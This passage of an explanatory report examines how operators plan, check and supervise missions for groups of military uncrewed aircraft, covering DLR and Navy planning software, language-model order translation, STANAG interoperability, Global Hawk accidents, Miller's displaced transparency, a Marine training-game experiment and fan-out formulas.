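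The DLR researchers have designed a cockpit around this kind of exchange. In one of their scenarios, a fighter pilot is responsible for four drones. In *Mission Management in Human Autonomy Teams*, Ernst, Thomas-Friedrich and Friedrich (2026) have the pilot define objectives and set priorities, while a planner gathers information and proposes plans for all the aircraft. When a value such as risk moves outside its preset limits, the planner offers alternatives. In their worked example, an air-defence missile system appears beside the runway of an airfield the drones are to attack. The planner proposes two new plans, and the pilot compares them side by side. In such cases, the pilot might have to choose between a better chance of success and a better chance that the drones survive.

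In a workshop, German air force pilots asked the researchers for a quick way to give the planner no-fly zones, points of interest and standing rules such as "Always keep 50% of UAV within X miles to ownship", meaning half the drones near the pilot's own aircraft. They preferred to adjust a plan at a high level, by changing the acceptable risk or prioritizing tasks over timing, within the commander's intent. They also wanted the drones to fly as autonomously as possible, to keep their own workload down.

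Even the 50% rule has to be defined more precisely before a planner can use it. With four drones, two have to stay near the fighter. If the enemy shoots down one of these two, only one of the remaining three is close, and the planner would have to call another back from its task to meet the rule. The pilot may have wanted that, or may have meant only that half of the original four should start near the fighter. It is also unclear whether a drone that has lost its link should count.

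The scores also need careful interpretation. A sample screen in the DLR design gives a plan 60% for compliance with objectives, 80% for risk and 40% for overall success. The overall score is consistent with averaging the compliance score and 100% minus the risk, although Ernst and colleagues give no formula. If the score is calculated this way, a plan that completes every task but is certain to lose every drone would still score 50%.

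The concept is at an early stage. Thomas-Friedrich and colleagues report the pilots' opinions of a mock-up but not how many pilots took part. Ernst and colleagues go into much more detail about displaying plans than about entering preferences. The design also needs a working link between the aircraft, and the researchers leave jamming to later work.

### Sketches on a map

Officers often plan with a course-of-action sketch, a map on which standard symbols mark units, movements and boundaries. The three lines in the West Point study were phase lines, common symbols that units use to coordinate their advance. According to Aldridge and colleagues, an expert programmer currently needs minutes to hours to turn a sketch into instructions for a robot, and PETAAR is meant to convert the sketch directly.

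The software has to identify each symbol, fix it to coordinates and work out what it requires of the robot. Identification is easy if the user picks symbols from a menu, as in the Android Team Awareness Kit, a map application that soldiers already use and that PETAAR builds on. The other two steps are harder because drawings can be ambiguous and imprecise. An arrow may mean "go exactly this way" or "go roughly north". On a 1:50,000 map, a pen line two millimetres wide covers 100 metres of ground, so the robot could end up on either bank of a river.

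In the West Point study, participants judged from the sketch where each phase line ran and placed the waypoints themselves, so the study did not test this conversion. Aldridge and colleagues plan to add a synchronisation matrix, a table of which unit does what and when, so that the robots can time their movements with the rest of the force. This would fill one gap in a sketch, which shows shapes and positions well but has no good way to express conditions such as "unless" or "only after".

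### Plain language and language models

Soldiers already give orders in words, and words can express conditions. The difficulty is that speakers leave things out. Barnes and colleagues give the example of telling a robot to put a glass of water down. A person would look for a table, but a robot that follows only the literal words might drop the glass or leave it on the floor.

Engineers dealt with this for years by restricting the language. Barnes and colleagues considered a small fixed vocabulary more efficient than open conversation for simple orders. They also describe Controlled English, which combines a specialist vocabulary and grammar with AI for one field, such as military intelligence. In a laboratory, such software helped a person analyze intelligence, but they worried that it would be brittle in new situations.

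Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, remove most of the restrictions on what the operator can say. The Pentagon is seeking more flexible language with its Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, a software layer between a commander and a mixed fleet of uncrewed vehicles. The software must turn voice, text and touch input into machine instructions for any make of vehicle. In January, the Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026) announced up to $100 million in prizes. The Unit, which brings commercial technology into the armed forces, runs the challenge with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG). Vendors compete in increasingly difficult sprints and drop out if they fail one.

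Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, the Group's director, wants people to command machines "through plain language that expresses desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities". This list nearly matches the contents of a complete plan, but it omits what to do when the link fails. The aim, according to Breaking Defense (2026), is for one service member without special training to direct a whole group of vehicles, instead of a trained operator steering each by remote control.

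According to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI voice technology picked for Pentagon's drone swarm competition* (2026), at least two successful entries included an open model from OpenAI. Anonymous sources told the newspaper that the model would only translate commanders' spoken orders into digital instructions, and would not operate the swarm or handle targeting. In one of the entries, Applied Intuition would supply the interface and Noda AI the software that controls the drones. Even with this restriction on the model, a mistake in translation can do as much damage as a mistake in flying the drones, because translation turns the operator's intent into the machine's task.

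A careful design puts several checks after the language model. Suppose the operator says, "Search the north valley first and stay clear of the village." The model fills in a form with fields for the area, the order of search and the forbidden zones. A format check can reject a form with an empty field or an impossible altitude, and a map check can reject a place that doesn't exist. The planner can then report that there isn't enough fuel for the task.

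None of these would catch a form that is valid but wrong. The operator never said how far "clear of the village" is. If the model enters 500 metres and the operator meant three kilometres, the form is complete and the plan will run. Designers can reduce the risk by having the model leave unstated values blank and ask the operator for them. They can also have the software read the order back to the operator before launch. The read-back should come from the completed form, because a model that rephrases the original sentence could do so accurately even if it filled in the form wrongly.

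A test of a system that turns spoken orders into mission plans needs two figures: the share of orders that produce a workable plan and the share that produce the plan the speaker wanted. The first is much easier to measure, since a computer can do it, and it may be far higher than the second. The Defense Innovation Unit's announcement sets no minimum for either. A fair trial would also count how many wrong plans the checks stopped, because an operator might manage well with a model that often makes errors if nearly all of them are caught before launch.

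### Getting the plan to vehicles from different makers

A finished plan still has to reach the vehicle in a form that its software can process. Manufacturers long supplied each type of aircraft with its own control station and message formats, so a force needed a separate station for each type it flew. NATO addressed this with STANAG 4586, a standardisation agreement that divides the control station into a common core and a vehicle-specific module. The module translates between the common messages and the aircraft's own. The agreement also defines five levels of interoperability. At the first, a station receives an aircraft's sensor data through another system, and at the second it receives them directly. The third level adds control of the sensors, the fourth control of the flight, and the fifth launch and landing. NATO's later work on STANAG 4817 extends this approach to stations that control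 vehicles in the air, on land and at sea.

The US armed services have gone further by standardising the connections inside the vehicle's software. The Navy uses the Unmanned Maritime Autonomy Architecture (UMAA), which divides the software into services, each defined by its function and the messages it exchanges, according to slides from the Defense Standardization Program (2020). The Navy should be able to replace one company's navigation program with another's without changing the rest of the software, provided both send and receive the specified messages. MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, calls UMAA both a solution and a challenge.

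The Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA) is a set of interfaces for aircraft mission software. The Navy used it in December 2025 with two BQM-177A jets, which normally serve as flying targets. Southern Maryland News Net's *U.S. Navy Demonstrates AI-Enabled Autonomy for Future Collaborative Combat Aircraft* reports that Kratos supplied the jets, Shield AI supplied the autonomy software, and CTSI supplied the mission planning and the pilot's interface. A simulated F/A-18 fighter directed the jets to defend patrol areas, and they responded when two simulated enemy aircraft approached.

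*Navy demonstrates AI autonomy on BQM-177A target* (2025), from the Navy's aviation command, NAVAIR, describes a layer below the mission software in which control laws turn high-level commands into flight control inputs in real time. An order to defend an area therefore goes through several translations before the aircraft's control surfaces move.

On 10 September 2026, the Navy tested sending a mission plan from its planners to an autonomous aircraft during the Gray Flag exercise at the Point Mugu range in California (Ryan, 2026, *Navy Tests Mission Planning for Autonomous Aircraft*). Planners set the aircraft's roles, timing, authorities and limitations in the Navy's existing mission planning system. New software, Collaborative Autonomy Mission Planning (CAMP), translated these into a format for autonomous aircraft, and an MQ-20 Avenger, a jet standing in for future models, carried out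 its part. The exercise ended with a review of the results. The Navy intends CAMP to work with many aircraft and autonomy programs, so that planners don't have to prepare a separate version for each.

Captain Todd Keith, the Navy's programme manager, said the connection "can reduce the burden on our operators", as Ceder (2026) also reports. The aircraft's maker, General Atomics, went further in its press release, Seapower's *GA-ASI, U.S. Navy to Demonstrate Collaborative Autonomous Mission Planning for Simulated Battle* (2026), which credits the software with understanding the commander's intent and adapting the plan in real time. But the company also says the software received the objectives, constraints and threats as A-GRA data. The exercise is good evidence that such data can pass from the Navy's planning system to an aircraft that acts on them. It is weaker evidence that the software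 understands intent, because people had already put the intent into data. Some participants were simulated, and the three accounts give no planning times or error counts.

The services also want fewer controllers. Shephard Media's *US military seeks common controllers for drones and robotic systems* describes notices from the Air Force, Army, Marine Corps and Special Operations Command seeking controllers that can handle several vehicles of different types and sizes. In June 2025 the Navy demonstrated planning software for mixed groups of air, surface and underwater vehicles, according to its *Navy Successfully Demonstrates Swarm Mission Planning Tech* (2025).

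A shared message format ensures that vehicles can process the same order, but they may still carry it out differently. On the order "hold here", a small helicopter hovers, a boat may drift with the current, and a jet flies a circle several kilometres wide. Such differences are particularly dangerous when vehicles lose their communications link. If the format has no field for the lost-link rule, each vehicle follows its maker's default, and two aircraft in a group of four may go home while the others carry on.

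### The example mission written twice

The third of the four aircraft has sectors 5 and 6. Its plan as waypoints might look like this.

| Waypoint | Minute | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Corridor | 25 | Fly on |
| 2. Edge of sector 5 | 60 | Start the camera and fly a fixed pattern over the sector |
| 3. Edge of sector 6 | 90 | Fly a fixed pattern over the sector |
| 4. Exit | 120 | Circle for ten minutes awaiting orders, then go home |
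| 5. Base | 190 | Land |

A typical lost-link rule would send the aircraft back to waypoint 2 after five minutes without contact, where it would circle for ten minutes before going home. If the same mission were written as goals and constraints, it would consist of the entries in the table of plan contents, and the aircraft would be free to choose a path within each sector. The aircraft would also carry an onboard planner, and its recognition software would count something as a possible find if it scored at least 0.8.

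At minute 70 the adversary starts to jam the radio link over sectors 5 to 8. The aircraft flying by waypoints turns back at minute 75, with half of sector 5 searched. Waypoint 2 lies just outside the jamming, so contact returns and the operator sends the aircraft in again. It loses the link again and turns back five minutes later. This can repeat until the search hour ends, unless the operator notices the cause and changes the lost-link rule.

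The operator could have avoided this with a rule to carry on regardless, and the aircraft would then have searched both sectors on time. But if it passed over a column of trucks at minute 80, it would record them and fly on, because the list doesn't include instructions for what to do after a find. The operator would not learn of the trucks until after minute 120, when, at 50 kilometres an hour, they could be more than 30 kilometres away.

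An aircraft programmed with goals and constraints keeps searching when the link drops. At minute 80 the trucks score 0.9, so it circles them until minute 90 and records which way they are heading. It finishes sector 5 at minute 100 and has 20 minutes left for sector 6, enough to search two thirds of it. The operator gets better information about the trucks, though still late, but a third of sector 6 goes unsearched. False alarms would leave more unsearched. Circling three rocks that each score above 0.8 would take 30 minutes, as long as searching a whole sector, and the operator can't reject them while the link is down. A limit on the total time spent circling would limit the lost search time.

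Another weakness of the goal-based plan is that when the third aircraft goes silent, the operator doesn't know whether it is still searching. If the planner on the ground treats the aircraft as lost, it may send another to sectors 5 and 6, and if the silent aircraft is still working, both will search the same ground, perhaps at the same altitude. If the planner treats it as still working but it has crashed, no aircraft searches the most important part of the area. The simplest fix is to give both planners the same rules before launch, for example that a silent aircraft keeps its sectors until minute 130 and that each aircraft has its own altitude. With fixed waypoints and a rule to carry on after losing contact, the operator at least knows where a silent aircraft should be.

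Jamming may also block satellite navigation, which would impair both versions because waypoints, sector edges and forbidden areas are all defined by coordinates. An aircraft unsure of its position can miss its pattern or cross the border without its software detecting a violation. Eurasia Review's *US Navy Demonstrates Successful Drone Ship Landing Without GPS*, a reprinted Navy release, describes a drone that used cameras and motion sensors to fly mission tasks and land on a moving ship without satellite signals. The release gives no figures for position error. Without such a system, the operator should plan wider margins around the border and add a separate rule for lost navigation, such as climbing and flying south by compass until the signal returns.

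A mix of fixed waypoints and goals with constraints looks best for this mission. The aircraft would follow fixed waypoints in and out, because other aircraft use the same corridor, and goals with constraints during the search hour. The plan would also set a place and time for each silent aircraft to leave the jamming and report.

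## Checking the plan and preparing the operator before launch

Once the plan for the four aircraft is complete, the operator has to check whether it will make them do what the commander wants. The operator can correct some mistakes by radio during the flight, but not mistakes in the instructions for the jammed area, which have to be found before take-off. It makes sense to start with the checks that software can do alone, because they remove plans that can't work and let people concentrate on whether a workable plan is the right one.

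### Automatic validation

Validation software compares the plan with maps and with a model of the aircraft. To check terrain, it should follow the whole line between two waypoints and find the highest ground within a margin on each side, since two waypoints at 500 metres may both lie over low ground with a 600-metre hill between them. To check forbidden areas, it has to allow for the width of the aircraft's turns and for errors in its position. If the aircraft chooses its own path within a sector, there is no set line to check, so the software has to test the worst case, such as a turn at the corner nearest the border.

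The fuel check is mostly addition, but a check that assumes still air would miss the effect of a headwind on the reserve. An aircraft in the example mission that uses all its time lands after 240 minutes with its 30-minute reserve intact, so the plan passes. Suppose the base is 200 kilometres away and the aircraft flies at 200 kilometres an hour. If a headwind of 50 kilometres an hour develops during the search, the flight home takes 80 minutes instead of 60, and the reserve shrinks to ten minutes.

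The data used in the checks also go out of date, for instance when somebody builds a radio mast. Air Combat Command's *RQ-4—Operations Procedures* (2026) is the US Air Force manual for the Global Hawk, a large uncrewed reconnaissance jet that follows routes loaded in advance. It requires planners to review updates to published flight information and make sure existing plans still clear all obstacles.

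Validation can't detect that a safe plan is for the wrong place. If the operator types sector 3 instead of sector 5, the plan will still pass every check. Validation also misses hazards that nobody put into the model. In March 1999 a Global Hawk crashed after picking up a flight termination signal, a command that deliberately ends a flight, from Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada. FlightGlobal reports that the aircraft was flying in a different frequency zone, and that the ranges had to coordinate frequencies only within their own areas. Checks of terrain, fuel and borders would not have found this risk.

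### Restating the plan in the operator's terms

In the next check, the system restates the whole stored plan in language the operator would use, much as it reads back spoken orders. For the third aircraft, the restatement might read: "Search sectors 5 and 6 from minute 60 to minute 120. If contact is lost, keep searching and leave at minute 120. Do not search the strip within one kilometre of the border." An operator who wanted that strip searched would probably notice the last sentence, but could easily overlook the same gap on a map full of lines.

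A restatement can reveal wrong places, wrong priorities and misunderstood rules. It is much less likely to reveal omissions, because a rule that nobody wrote doesn't appear in it. Length is also a problem, since a Global Hawk plan can have hundreds of waypoints and few people would carefully read a sentence about each.

Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues, who study how planning software can explain itself, suggest a way to shorten the software's restatement of the plan. They criticise explanations that go through the machine's reasoning in its own terms, which they call "soliloquy", and argue that an explanation should address the points where the machine's model of the task differs from the person's. A restatement built on this idea would begin with whatever departs from the order, the last plan flown or normal values. To do this, the software needs information about what the operator expects,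 which it can get easily by asking. "Where will aircraft 3 be at minute 125 if the link is still down?" has one right answer, and a wrong one reveals a fault in either the plan or the operator's understanding of it.

### Simulated runs

A simulator runs the plan faster than real time and can add failures. Suppose each aircraft is in the air for 240 minutes and the planners want to test four failures (link, camera, engine and satellite navigation) separately at each ten-minute mark. That takes 24 × 4 = 96 runs per aircraft. Testing every pair of these failures takes 96 × 95 / 2 = 4,560 runs. A computer can do that many runs, but nobody can watch them all, so the software should report only those in which an aircraft broke a limit, ran short of fuel or ended up somewhere unexpected.

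Simulation is the best check for finding rules that work separately but fail together, such as a lost-link rule that sends an aircraft through airspace another aircraft is using. It also lets the operator rehearse. *This Is My Robot* (Yurkovich, 2020) describes a simulator from DARPA's Squad X programme that let infantry squad leaders change what friendly and enemy forces did, adjust their robots' behaviour and practise complex missions. Yurkovich found no data on whether the simulator affected trust or mental workload.

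However, a simulator is built on its makers' assumptions. On 6 April 2026 a YFQ-42A, one of the new uncrewed jets meant to accompany fighters, crashed shortly after take-off. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes the crash to an autopilot miscalculation of the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. A simulator with the same error would have shown a normal take-off.

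### A second person and a recorded decision

A second person can notice when a plan does not match what the commander intended, such as when it sends the aircraft to the wrong valley, which software cannot recognise. The review is likely to work better if the reviewer uses the commander's order to work out roughly where the aircraft should go before opening the plan. A reviewer who starts with the finished plan may only confirm that it is internally consistent.

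On the Global Hawk, unit leaders approve each mission plan and add it to a list, and crews must confirm that they have loaded an approved version. This guards against flying an old draft, but an approved plan with a gap in it can stay in use for a long time.

In June 2018 a Global Hawk was on its way to the Middle East when its engine failed. It glided for almost an hour towards the naval station at Rota in Spain but couldn't reach the runway, and the pilot ditched it in the sea, at a cost of $98.83 million. Air & Space Forces Magazine, citing the accident investigation, reports that three airfields in Portugal were closer, but for administrative reasons nobody had added them to the list of available airfields, so the approved plan had no waypoints for them. The pilot couldn't improvise either, because Global Hawk pilots did not learn to land the aircraft manually.

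Software could have found this gap by checking, at every point on the route, whether the plan included an airfield within gliding distance. But the flight might still have gone ahead, because investigators reported that similar flights had done so since 2015 with gaps that people knew about and considered acceptable. The 2026 manual calls for an approved emergency airfield within 150 nautical miles (278 kilometres) along the whole main route, as far as practical. Where there is none, the authority that ordered the mission accepts the risk.

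The record of a go or no-go decision should name the version of the plan, the checks it passed, the warnings still open, the person who accepted each one, and the conditions under which the approval lapses. For example, a record might read: "Go, version 7. Aircraft 4 has no airfield within glide range for 12 minutes; accepted by the squadron commander. Void if the headwind exceeds 40 kilometres an hour." Air Combat Command similarly requires written permission to skip the planning session before a sensitive reconnaissance flight. The permission covers only that mission and must come from a senior commander or a delegate of at least two-star rank. A record won't reveal an error that the earlier checks missed, but it makes it harder to launch with a known problem that nobody has agreed to accept.

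### The Global Hawk taxi accident

On 6 December 1999 a Global Hawk landed safely at Edwards Air Force Base in California and then ran off the runway, because its plan set a taxi speed of 155 knots (287 kilometres an hour). Aviation Week's *High taxi speed caused Global Hawk accident, board says* reports the mistaken speed, citing the Air Force's announcement.

*Human Factors Implications of Unmanned Aircraft Accidents* (Williams, 2006), a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration, explains how the plan came to include a taxi speed of 155 knots. The planning software treated any altitude difference above a set amount between consecutive waypoints as a descent, and entered the aircraft's descent speed of 155 knots. Its developers hadn't expected two waypoints on the ground to differ by that much, but two taxi waypoints did. The crew did not know about the entry. When they ordered the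 aircraft to taxi, it accelerated, failed to make a turn and its nose gear collapsed.

The RAND Corporation's history of the programme, *Innovative Development*, explains why nobody found the error. The aircraft was returning early because of a temperature problem in its electronics bay, and traffic at Edwards forced it onto a secondary backup plan for landing and taxiing. Nobody had validated the taxi commands for that backup. Planning a mission took weeks or months, and the staff worked on five or more missions at a time, using an Air Force planning system that was not designed for such long flights. A squadron that did up to half of the planning said afterwards that it had expected a breakdown.

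The two accounts agree that the aircraft followed its plan and that the plan was wrong, but they differ on some details. Williams says the aircraft landed at an alternate airport, while RAND and Aviation Week say it landed at Edwards. RAND also says the faulty plan had the aircraft accelerate and turn right, as it would after take-off, and doesn't mention the descent speed.

| Check | What it needed in order to catch the 155 knots |
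|---|---|
| Automatic validation | A maximum speed for ground waypoints, applied to every backup plan |
| Restatement | A line giving the taxi speed after a backup landing |
| Simulated run | A run of that backup that continued after touchdown |
| Second person | Enough time to read a part of the plan that nobody expected to use |
| Go or no-go record | A list of the backups that nobody had validated |

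A speed limit for ground waypoints would have been the simplest safeguard, but the developers had not foreseen the problem. Simulating the run would have required less foresight, because the simulation would have shown the aircraft running off the runway whatever the cause. Either check would have had to cover the backup routes as well as the main one. The accident stopped test flights until March 2000, and the programme changed its validation procedures afterwards.

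### Miller's case for displaced transparency

These checks have a second use. An operator who has gone through them knows a good deal about what the aircraft will do, and can draw on that knowledge when the link is down. Christopher Miller, who studies how people delegate work to automation (and is not the Miller of the tanker study), developed this into an argument for displaced transparency:

1. People generally work better with a machine, and trust it more, when they know what it is doing, why, and what it will do next.
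2. Taking in this information costs attention, and operators have least to spare during the mission. Shortage of attention is often the reason for automating in the first place. With jamming, the information may not arrive at all.
3. Much of it is available at other times. People settle goals, reasons and backup plans beforehand, and can go over the machine's decisions afterwards.
4. Human teams already work this way. They plan and debrief together, and some of the best teams talk less than others while they work.
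5. Designers should therefore move much of the explanation to the quieter periods before and after the mission.

Miller illustrates this with a single-vehicle reconnaissance mission, which has the same timetable as the four-aircraft example based on it. Under the agreed plan, if the vehicle has found a target by 2:00, it watches the target for another hour; otherwise, it leaves. The table shows what the supervisor can work out at three moments.

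| Time | Message received | What it is doing | Why | What comes next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0:45 | None | Flying to the area | To begin the search | Starts searching at 1:00 |
| 1:30 | "Target found" | Searching | To cover the area | Stays to watch from 2:00 |
| 2:15 | "Watching" | Watching a target | It found one during the search | Finishes watching at 3:00 |

In the first row, the supervisor can answer all three questions without any message. In the other two rows, the supervisor needs a very short message, and most of its meaning comes from the plan.

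Miller argues that a shared plan reduces the communication needed even when events depart from it, because the vehicle has to report only what has changed. If it reports a fuel leak while watching a target, the supervisor already knows roughly where it is and how far it has to fly home, and can work out that it must stop watching. Miller accepts that the supervisor's picture can be wrong after such a change, and that the supervisor won't notice the error if the vehicle reports nothing.

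This is a good reply only when a short message can get through. In the example mission, the third aircraft is due to start on sector 6 at minute 90. At minute 95, an operator who relies on the timetable will assume it is there, but it is still over sector 5 because it spent ten minutes circling the trucks. An operator who also remembers the circling rule knows that it could be in either sector. So the briefing should cover how far the aircraft may deviate from the timetable and when silence should count as a sign of trouble.

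In Miller's account, people ask for an explanation when they notice a disagreement, and they may not ask when they wrongly believe they agree. The crew at Edwards had no reason to ask about taxi speed, so an explanation available only on request would not have helped them. This is a good reason to make the restatement a compulsory step.

### What to teach about the machine's limits

*Multimodal, Adaptable, and Dynamic Human Autonomy Team Relationships* (Barber, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues, 2022) divides preparation into training and a briefing before each mission. Training should explain the system's purpose and how it was meant to work, as well as its controls. The briefing should cover how the system will do the day's task, the methods it uses, and how the day's conditions affect those methods. The paper's example is an Air Force system that proposes responses to small hostile drones.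 The system gives no reason when a response is unavailable, and in some conditions it may act without the operator's approval. Operators who don't know those conditions can find its actions confusing, which affects how far they trust and rely on it.

Some command names don't make a system's limits clear. A U.S. Air Force briefing on the Global Hawk warns that its "Land" command does not guarantee that the aircraft will avoid terrain, though a new operator could easily assume that it does.

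Numbers are the best way to teach operators the limits of recognition software, since calibrated trust means relying on a machine only as far as its reliability in the situation allows. Suppose the software in the example mission finds eight trucks in ten on open ground but only four in ten under trees, and that a sector has an even chance of containing a truck before the search. If the aircraft finds nothing, that chance falls to 17% in an open sector but only to 38% in a wooded one. An operator who knows only that the software is "80% accurate" will treat the two empty results as equally reassuring.

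Past accidents are also useful teaching material. The U.S. Air Force's *Road to Wings* (2020) collects serious accidents involving the MQ-9 drone and encourages students to discuss with their instructors what they would have done to prevent each one.

Air Combat Command normally gives a Global Hawk mission crew six hours for planning and briefing, and never less than four, and the crew must plan together. If a flight runs late and the relief crew has missed a required planning session, the flight ends early. The Air Force in effect requires a crew to know the plan before taking over the aircraft. Miller does not settle how much planning is worthwhile.

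### The training-game experiment

Yurkovich, a Marine Corps major at the Naval Postgraduate School, tested whether people would trust a robot more if they had trained it themselves. In February 2020, 40 infantry Marines played a video game in which they drove a small tracked robot. One group was told that the robot was learning from the way they played, and the other that the game would teach them what the robot could do and that its autonomous mode was the best in the industry.

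Each Marine then chose remote control or autonomous mode for a real robot, which searched a courtyard and a building while the Marine counted coloured blocks on another screen. The counting stood in for a squad leader's other duties. An eye tracker recorded how often each Marine looked at the robot's video.

| Result | Told they were training the robot | Told they were learning about it |
|---|---|---|
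| Chose autonomous mode | 12 of 19 | 9 of 21 |
| Average looks at the robot's video | 37.2 | 36.6 |
| Average trust score, out of 7 | 4.79 | 4.96 |
| Average time spent on the game | 19 minutes | 15 minutes |

Of all the measures, including the counting task, only game time showed a statistically significant difference. Yurkovich suggests that the extra time and the choice of mode may mean that users prefer a robot they have trained. The extra time may also just mean that people play more carefully when they think a robot is copying them.

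The training was staged: the game recorded nothing about the players' behaviour, and a hidden person drove the robot. For the first group, the driver imitated four of each player's habits, such as crossing the courtyard fast or slowly. The experiment therefore tested the effect of believing one has trained a robot, combined with a rough imitation of what that training would produce. The 19 Marines who chose remote control were told that the controller was broken and had to use autonomous mode, which Yurkovich thinks may have affected the results. He had planned for 50 participants, enough to detect only a fairly large effect, but lost ten to bad weather and the unit's own training.

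The null results aren't evidence against training games in general. Both groups played almost the same game, so both had the same chance to learn the robot's limits, and there was no comparison group without a game. The procedure also included no staged failure, so it couldn't test whether anyone had learned when to distrust the robot.

Yurkovich describes an earlier simulation study by Robert Gutzwiller and John Reeder that gives a reason to measure choice and trust separately. Participants picked search plans from software that a person had helped to train more often than plans from software that had learned alone, but they gave the former lower trust scores. However, other people had trained the software, and participants might have rated software they had helped to train differently.

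Explanation before a mission has had even less direct testing. Miller proposed a laboratory experiment in which a person sends a robot to fetch a medical kit from one of several rooms, and the researchers vary how much information the person and the robot each have about the other's picture of the building. He had not run it when he published the argument. Barber and colleagues later designed an experiment to measure the benefit of explanation before, during and after a task. A test of displaced transparency for the four-aircraft mission would have to include a long period without contact and an aircraft that departs from its plan. The researchers could then ask briefed and unbriefed operators where the aircraft is and how sure they are.

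## How many vehicles one operator can supervise

Fan-out is the number of vehicles one operator can supervise at once. Even a well-briefed operator can attend to only one aircraft at a time, and the others must fly unaided in the meantime. In 2012 the Defense Science Board found that most uncrewed systems still needed at least two people per vehicle, one to operate it and another to study its data or protect the operator. Published figures for one operator now range from two vehicles to 174, mostly because the vehicles needed different things from their operators and the counts differed in what they included.

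### Neglect time and interaction time

The usual estimate needs only two durations, which Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, set out for ground robots. Neglect time is how long a vehicle performs acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long the operator takes to bring it back to acceptable performance, including the time spent working out what is wrong. Then:

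fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If an aircraft flies well for 180 seconds unattended and each intervention takes 30 seconds, the fan-out is 180 / 30 + 1 = 7. The operator has time for six other aircraft during the 180 seconds that the first one flies unattended.

To measure neglect time, engineers choose a minimum level of performance, give a robot random starting points and goals, and time how long it takes to fall below that level. The result depends on the terrain as much as on the robot, because more obstacles mean more stops. Slowing the robot also inflates its neglect time, because it takes longer to reach the next obstacle, even though it gets less done. Interaction time is harder to measure because operators spend much of it thinking, which their control inputs don't show.

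Olsen and Goodrich therefore also suggest measuring fan-out directly. One way is to add robots until the team's results stop improving, which takes many trials. Another is to give a person more robots than anyone could use and count at intervals how many are working acceptably.

Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* uses an equivalent formula that divides a robot's activity time by its interaction time. *FleetScape* (2026), which tests an interface for supervising fleets of inspection drones, measured these times. Each drone needed its pilot about once every 263 seconds. Relaunching a drone after charging took the pilot about five seconds, steering it by hand after a collision warning or a loss of satellite navigation took 38, and changing its route took 51. Take-offs made up half of the interventions, so these times give a fan-out of roughly nine to twelve drones, depending on the mix of the other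 two interventions. But a drone that needs help just as the pilot starts to reroute another may have to wait 51 seconds, and the formula does not account for that delay.

### Waiting time

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, put the waiting into the denominator:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

A vehicle may wait because the operator is busy with another one or hasn't noticed that it needs help. It also waits while the operator thinks about its problem, but Cummings and Mitchell count that as interaction time. If the aircraft in the earlier example wait 30 seconds on average, the fan-out drops from 7 to 180 / (30 + 30) + 1 = 4, with the same aircraft and controls. Cummings and Mitchell warn that even this lower figure is an upper limit and shouldn't be read as a prediction.

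An experiment tested the idea on 12 people, nine of whom had piloting experience. Each supervised four simulated aircraft attacking enemy air defences. The aircraft followed their routes by themselves, and the participants changed the plan when something unexpected happened, seven times in one half-hour session and 13 times in the other. Four versions of the software offered different amounts of help.

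In the busier session, including waiting time lowered the estimated capacity by between 36% and 67%. Problems that operators hadn't noticed caused more of the waiting than queues did, accounting for 63% of it in the quieter session and 72% in the busier one. The smallest reduction, 36%, came with software that armed and fired the weapons itself unless the operator objected. Another version warned of busy periods ahead and suggested changes to the schedule. Its users became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they did not effectively control even their four aircraft. Only three people used each version, so the exact percentages mean little, but the results do show that an aid meant to save operators' attention can take up more of it.

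*Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) splits neglect time into the time a robot can really manage alone and the time its operator thinks it can. If the aircraft can manage alone for 180 seconds but its operator trusts it for only 90, the operator will check it twice as often as necessary, and the fan-out without waiting falls from 7 to 4. An operator who trusts it for 300 seconds could in theory supervise 11, but each would perform badly for two minutes of every cycle. Better autonomy therefore raises fan-out only if operators learn how much better it is. In the study's experiment, the two most common models both overestimated what people achieved.

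All these formulas assume that the vehicles work independently. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues, 2023) cites an example in which two robots push the corners of a box. The operator has to switch back and forth between them to keep the box straight, so a second robot more than doubles the work. Group commands reduce the work per vehicle, since one order can move ten vehicles. But *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (Perkins, 2025) found across three experiments that group commands made it harder to observe and direct any single vehicle. If a commander needs to know what one particular aircraft is doing, the operator can supervise fewer vehicles than group commands would otherwise allow.

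### The worst minute

An operator can supervise seven aircraft at this fan-out only by being busy every second, with each aircraft needing help just as the operator finishes with the previous one, but in practice requests overlap. If each of the four aircraft in the example mission needs attention for 30 seconds out of every 210, at random moments, two or more will need it at once about 10% of the time. With seven aircraft, the figure is 26%. Both figures are underestimates because an aircraft that has to wait continues to need attention.

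Emergencies are worse because they take longer to sort out. Suppose two aircraft develop faults that the plan has no rule for, and each fault takes the operator three minutes to handle. Aircraft 1 loses engine power with both listed airstrips out of reach. Half a minute later, a faulty compass turns aircraft 2 towards the border, five kilometres away. At 200 kilometres an hour, it crosses in 90 seconds, a minute before the operator has finished with aircraft 1.

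| Minute | Aircraft 1 | Aircraft 2 | Aircraft 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70:00 | Loses power; the operator starts looking for a landing place | Normal | Normal; the operator has just checked both |
| 70:30 | Still has the operator's attention | Turns towards the border | Normal |
| 72:00 | Still has the operator's attention | Crosses the border | Normal |
| 73:00 | On its way to a landing place | More than three kilometres over the border; the operator starts on it | Both now due for attention |
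| 76:00 | Gliding | On its way back | Unattended for six minutes, twice their neglect time |

The operator could turn to aircraft 2 first, but then aircraft 1 would keep losing height with no destination. This problem doesn't show up in the average for the hour. Routine work on four aircraft takes about 34 minutes and the two emergencies add six, so the operator is busy 67% of the time. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance dropped significantly only when operators were busy more than 70% of the time.

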